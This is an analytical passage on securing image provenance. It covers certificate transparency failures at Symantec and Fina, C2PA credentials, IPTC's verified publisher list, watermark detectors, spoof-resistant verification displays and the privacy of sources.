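On 14 September 2015 Thawte, a certificate authority owned by Symantec, issued a precertificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Google found it in the logs, as *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reported four days later. Symantec then disclosed 23 unauthorised test certificates. Google (2015) says it found several more in the logs within minutes. After another audit, Symantec reported a further 164 certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Without the logs, outsiders would have had little reason to doubt Symantec's figure of 23.

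Public logging worked less well in a more recent case. Between February 2024 and August 2025 Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the internet address of a Cloudflare service that looks up website addresses. Fina attributed them to mistakes in internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare did not respond until September 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued.

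Cloudflare runs a certificate-monitoring service for other companies. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare admits that its system did not send alerts for IP addresses, and that it had left alerts off for some of its own domains because it had not filtered them well enough. It also misjudged the first two reports from outsiders. Its customers likewise received too many alerts, because the service reported every routine renewal. More than 650,000 customer domains use the service, according to Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available*.

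The blog Educated Guesswork explains that these systems are meant to detect false certificates, not prevent them. An attacker who needs a false certificate for only an afternoon may finish before the entry appears in a log.

Shorter certificate lifetimes help when nobody is checking for bad certificates. The blog Unmitigated Risk argues that they would have cut the exposure in the Fina case from months to days. They would help less with pictures, because a time-stamp keeps a forgery valid after its certificate expires. But they would limit how long a thief could keep making new forgeries, unless the thief controlled the whole phone and could keep requesting certificates.

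### A public log for media certificates

C2PA does not seem to have an equivalent. It publishes searchable lists of conforming products and trusted certificate authorities, but its public descriptions of the programme mention no log of individual certificates. If an authority issued a certificate to an impostor in the Eastmoor Courier's name, the newspaper would have no obvious way to find it.

Copying the web's system would be complicated. A domain name is unique, so a monitor can search for it exactly, but to protect the Courier, a monitor would also have to detect "Eastmoor Courier Ltd" and versions with lookalike letters. And if phones use a new certificate for every picture, a complete log would record when people take photographs, even without their names.

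A log of only organisations' certificates would avoid most of the privacy problem and still include the names that forgers most want to use. It seems to be one of the more valuable additions C2PA could make, provided that validators rejected unlogged certificates and someone monitored the log on behalf of small newspapers.

### Verified publisher lists

The news industry already has something similar on a small scale. The standards body IPTC keeps a list of verified news publishers that validators can use alongside C2PA's list. Under IPTC's certificate policy, last updated in November 2026, IPTC confirms the publisher's identity, and one of five approved certificate authorities normally issues the certificate. The authority must check that the organisation exists and that the applicant represents it. IPTC then adds that particular certificate to a public list.

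Listing the certificate itself protects better than listing the authority that issued it. If an impostor persuades the same authority to issue a second certificate in the Courier's name, a validator that relies on IPTC's list will not recognise the new certificate. IPTC also refuses a certificate whose common name, the readable name inside it, is already in use by another listed organisation. It excludes certificates that a software vendor uses to sign for several customers, because listing one would make all those customers verified publishers.

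Verifiers that use IPTC's list still need to check whether a certificate has been revoked. IPTC keeps expired certificates on the list so that people can check old pictures, and it warns that a revoked certificate may remain there too. If someone else obtains a publisher's key, IPTC's credential policy generally gives the publisher up to 30 days to fix the problem, though IPTC can act immediately in safety-critical cases.

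According to IPTC, the BBC, Deutsche Welle and AFP are on the list, and Operation Overload has imitated all three. Nobody seems to have tested how much the list reduces impersonation. The list could stop a forger from signing as the BBC, but the campaign's videos have no signature, and viewers are used to seeing genuine clips without one.

### Web addresses and archives of originals

A newspaper that is not on a publisher list can still use its web address as a unique name. An identity assertion lets it sign a picture separately from the camera. C2PA recommends a time-stamp for this second signature. The signature should also cover the picture's hash, so that nobody can move the signature to another file. Paquin suggests that signers could publish their own certificates on their websites. Software could then report that the website's owner signed the picture, without relying on a certificate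 authority to confirm the signer's name.

A forger would probably respond with a lookalike web address, which worked well in the phishing experiments. They might also break into the website and replace the certificate, or wait for a newspaper to close and buy its old web address. C2PA's guidance describes a similar risk with social media accounts whose names change, and recommends time-stamps so that a name's new owner cannot pass as the previous owner.

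The Courier could also let people search an archive of its original pictures. In one of C2PA's examples, a citizen journalist films civil unrest and stores a copy of the video's manifest with a group of news organisations. Years later, someone replaces the manifest and passes the video off as new. A news producer uses the video's fingerprint to find the stored manifest, sees its older time-stamp and rejects the claim that the video is new.

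This works well against recycled pictures that someone has archived. A search for an entirely new fake finds no match, but that is evidence against the picture only if the archive is complete. The Courier could make the archive more complete by also storing fingerprints of its unpublished photographs, without displaying the pictures. A forger could still find a genuine picture that nobody had archived, register it first and claim to be its source.

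### Watermark keys and detectors

An AI company could put two watermarks in each picture and release a detector for only one, in line with the advice of Young and colleagues. A forger who probed the public detector might learn to imitate that mark, but the company would notice that the other was missing. A reader with only the public detector would still get the wrong answer until the company intervened. The method also fails if the forger copies both marks from a single genuine picture, as Souček and colleagues did with other watermarks.

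Changing the key frequently makes averaging attacks harder. But a detector that must try many keys needs a stricter threshold to avoid accidental matches, so it misses more damaged watermarks.

Limiting the use of a detector slows probing, though an attacker can get around the limits by opening many accounts. Young and colleagues suggest giving forensic investigators access to weaker signals that companies do not show the public. This is reasonable as long as the investigators include people outside a few large newsrooms, since people who are falsely accused may need the same evidence.

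When a watermark leads to a stored manifest, C2PA suggests a cross-check that is less strict than comparing exact hashes. The signer stores the original picture's fingerprint in the manifest, and software compares it with the fingerprint of the picture being checked. Ordinary recompression should pass this test, while an unrelated picture with a copied watermark should fail. A forger's best response is to start with a similar picture. If the forger paints small cracks onto a genuine Courier photograph of the bridge, the fingerprint may barely change, so a person would still need to compare the picture with a stored thumbnail.

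### Displays that content cannot imitate

Correct verification results are little use if a forger can convincingly imitate them. To make this harder, a browser could display provenance in its own interface, and a platform could show it in a fixed place outside the picture. In C2PA's example of a lookup service, the reader right-clicks a photograph and uses a browser extension to search for its manifest. The result then comes from software the reader chose rather than from the post.

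The browser experiments suggest that position alone does not protect against counterfeits, because people often accepted whole browser windows drawn inside web pages as real. Websites can also replace the browser's right-click menu with their own. On phones, an app often fills the screen, so there may be no visible frame.

Personalised displays try to solve this with something the forger cannot know. Rachna Dhamija and Doug Tygar proposed one such scheme, Dynamic Security Skins, in 2005 for logging in to websites such as banks. It has two parts:

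- The user chooses a photograph, which the browser stores and shows in its own password window. A fraudulent page cannot read the photograph, so it cannot draw a convincing copy of the window.
- During login, the browser and the bank separately compute the same abstract pattern from a shared secret. The bank displays its version on the page and the browser displays the expected version, so the user can compare them.

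Dhamija and Tygar designed the scheme as a Firefox extension, but no published trial seems to have measured how many fakes its users would catch. In the closest study, by Schechter and colleagues, nearly all the bank customers tested typed their passwords even though their personal picture was missing. Storing the picture only in the browser, rather than with the bank, would stop an attacker from fetching it, but users could still fail to notice that it was missing.

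A phone could likewise show provenance results over a secret photograph chosen by its owner. The forger of the Eastmoor picture could not copy that photograph, but could show a plain panel and hope that readers forgot to look for it. Readers who shared screenshots of their results would also reveal their secret photograph.

Requiring an action that content cannot intercept might work better. Some versions of Windows require users to press Ctrl+Alt+Delete before logging in, because ordinary programs cannot capture that combination. A phone could similarly reserve a button press for checking the picture on the screen. Users would not have to judge whether a panel was real, though they would have to remember to press the button. The phone would also need the original file or a surviving watermark, since the image on the screen contains no manifest.

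### Fake checking pages and the starting point of trust

An official website for checking pictures works on existing phones and browsers, but it also gives forgers one page to copy. They can make a lookalike page that approves the fake, then advertise it, link to it from the false post or print its address in a QR code. The more often people hear that they should use a checking page, the more natural such a link seems.

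Readers would also struggle to recognise the official page, because there are several genuine ones. The Content Authenticity Initiative and Adobe offer checking tools, as does IPTC's *Certificate lists for the Verified News Publishers programme*. *SSL at the CAI OTS Forum 2026* describes another, SSL.com's C2PA.sh. Someone warned about unfamiliar addresses might reasonably reject C2PA.sh, although it is genuine.

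People would still need a way to find a second page that listed the official checkers. Certificates have the same problem. A validator can trace a newspaper's certificate to an authority, and the authority to a trust list, but it cannot use that list to prove that the list is trustworthy. People eventually have to rely on something they learned another way. C2PA acknowledges this in its guidance, which describes signed provenance as carrying trust between a creator and an audience who already have a relationship outside the system.

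For most people, the starting point is the software that came with their phone or computer, which contains a list of certificate authorities. Others could be an address printed in the paper edition of the Courier, a telephone number an editor has used for years, or a lesson at school. None of these is perfectly safe, but a forger who has only a social media post cannot easily change them.

Forgers can instead look for people who have not yet found a starting point. Operation Overload did this on Bluesky by impersonating people who had no accounts there. Forgers can also persuade people to replace a good starting point, for example by getting them to add the forger's certificate authority to their software. C2PA advises developers to discourage users from adding individual authorities and to let them choose between complete lists instead.

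### Automatic blocking or the user's judgement

The strongest protections on the web do not require users to notice anything. Chrome rejects a certificate that lacks proof of logging. In the Fina case, Cloudflare notified Microsoft at 12:16 on 3 September 2025, and by 21:27 Microsoft was blocking the certificates that Cloudflare had identified. Fina did not finish revoking them until the next morning. Windows users were exposed for longer than users of Chrome or Firefox because Microsoft had trusted Fina, but the block protected them without requiring them to understand the problem.

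Blocking pictures automatically would be much riskier. Suppose a platform receives a million pictures with credentials, 1,000 of them forged, and its software blocks 99% of the forgeries and 1% of the genuine pictures. It would block 990 forgeries and 9,990 genuine pictures. Attackers could also suppress genuine pictures by damaging the pictures' manifests.

When a certificate has been revoked or a manifest belongs to another file, it would be safer for software to reject the credential but leave the picture visible. Readers should never see the signer's name presented as trusted in these cases. Software can detect such faults more reliably than readers can, but no certificate can establish whether a pictured event, such as a bridge collapse, really happened. Young and colleagues similarly recommend that tools consider showing the public only high-confidence results. This reduces the number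 of confusing signals, but readers may then see no difference between a failed forgery and an ordinary picture without credentials. A short explanation, such as "signature withdrawn", would give them more information, though an opponent could use it against an honest photographer whose camera maker had revoked every certificate.

### Small publishers

All these measures favour organisations that can prove who they are. In the credential policy it adopted in December 2024, IPTC calls its rules "potentially restrictive" and says applications are not yet open to everyone. It prioritises applicants partly by how easily it can confirm their identity and whether the initial programme already covers their market. A local newspaper such as the Courier could wait longer because a national broadcaster had joined first.

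Members of IPTC and the European Broadcasting Union can use a shorter application process, according to IPTC. Other applicants must show that their organisation's leadership has authorised the person applying. The ban on shared certificates is sound security, but it excludes a small newspaper that relies on its software vendor to sign its pictures.

IPTC replies that the programme is expanding in phases and that the rules will change. On a related complaint about who controls its trust list, C2PA says any organisation running a certificate authority can join if it meets the published requirements. That is a fair answer for certificate authorities, but it helps a newspaper with three employees less. Signing with a certificate published on its own website would cost the Courier much less, if popular validators supported it.

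### Exposure of sources

WITNESS has warned for years that provenance tools could endanger people who film abuses by identifying them, and that others could dismiss footage from anyone who did not use the tools. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (2025) notes that C2PA's own study of possible harms includes misuse by governments and the suppression of speech. C2PA replies that creators should be able to choose whether to use credentials and can remove some sensitive details. But the Forum cautions that companies may build products that override those choices, and that removed details may still be accessible.

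Archives of manifests increase the privacy risk. C2PA recognises that a watermark or fingerprint could lead from a redacted picture to an earlier manifest that still contains the private details. It recommends that creators be able to edit or remove stored manifests, or decide which ones the public can search. These controls protect a source only if the source knows about the archive and can reach its operator in time.

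A news agency might want to show that one of its photographers took a picture without itself being able to identify the photographer, so that no government could force it to reveal the name. The Pixel 10's single-use certificates do not allow this, because the issuer can still recognise each one. Paquin, who works at Microsoft, has built two prototypes that offer stronger protection. One uses a different kind of signature, which lets a photographer prove that they belong to the agency without revealing anything else. This signature would require a change to C2PA's specification.

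The other prototype replaces an ordinary signature with a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the picture has not changed, that a trusted authority issued the certificate, and that the certificate was valid when the software anonymised the picture. The proof hides the certificate's serial number and public key. Current validators would need to be modified to read the result.

Hiding a certificate's details protects privacy, but it also prevents a validator from looking the certificate up in a later list of revoked certificates. A forger with a stolen key could anonymise a fake before anyone discovered the theft, and the proof would still pass after the theft was discovered. Newsrooms might reasonably accept this risk to protect a source, but they would need other evidence before publishing the picture.

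### Control of the lists

A list of verified publishers has little power while only specialists use it, but it would have much more if platforms used it to decide what people see. The Journalism Trust Initiative, a separate certification scheme for news organisations, already offers its data to platforms so they can promote verified media and cut off traffic to anonymous disinformation sites. An exiled newspaper that hides its owners' names for their safety could look much like one of those sites to an automated system. A government could also pressure whoever runs the list.

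IPTC answers part of this concern by confirming only a publisher's identity and not judging its editorial position. C2PA's guidance allows applications to use different trust lists, so no single organisation has to decide for everyone. But validators with different lists will disagree about the same picture more often, which helps forgers. A common list with published reasons for each refusal and an independent appeal would reduce both problems, though someone would still have to appoint whoever hears the appeals.
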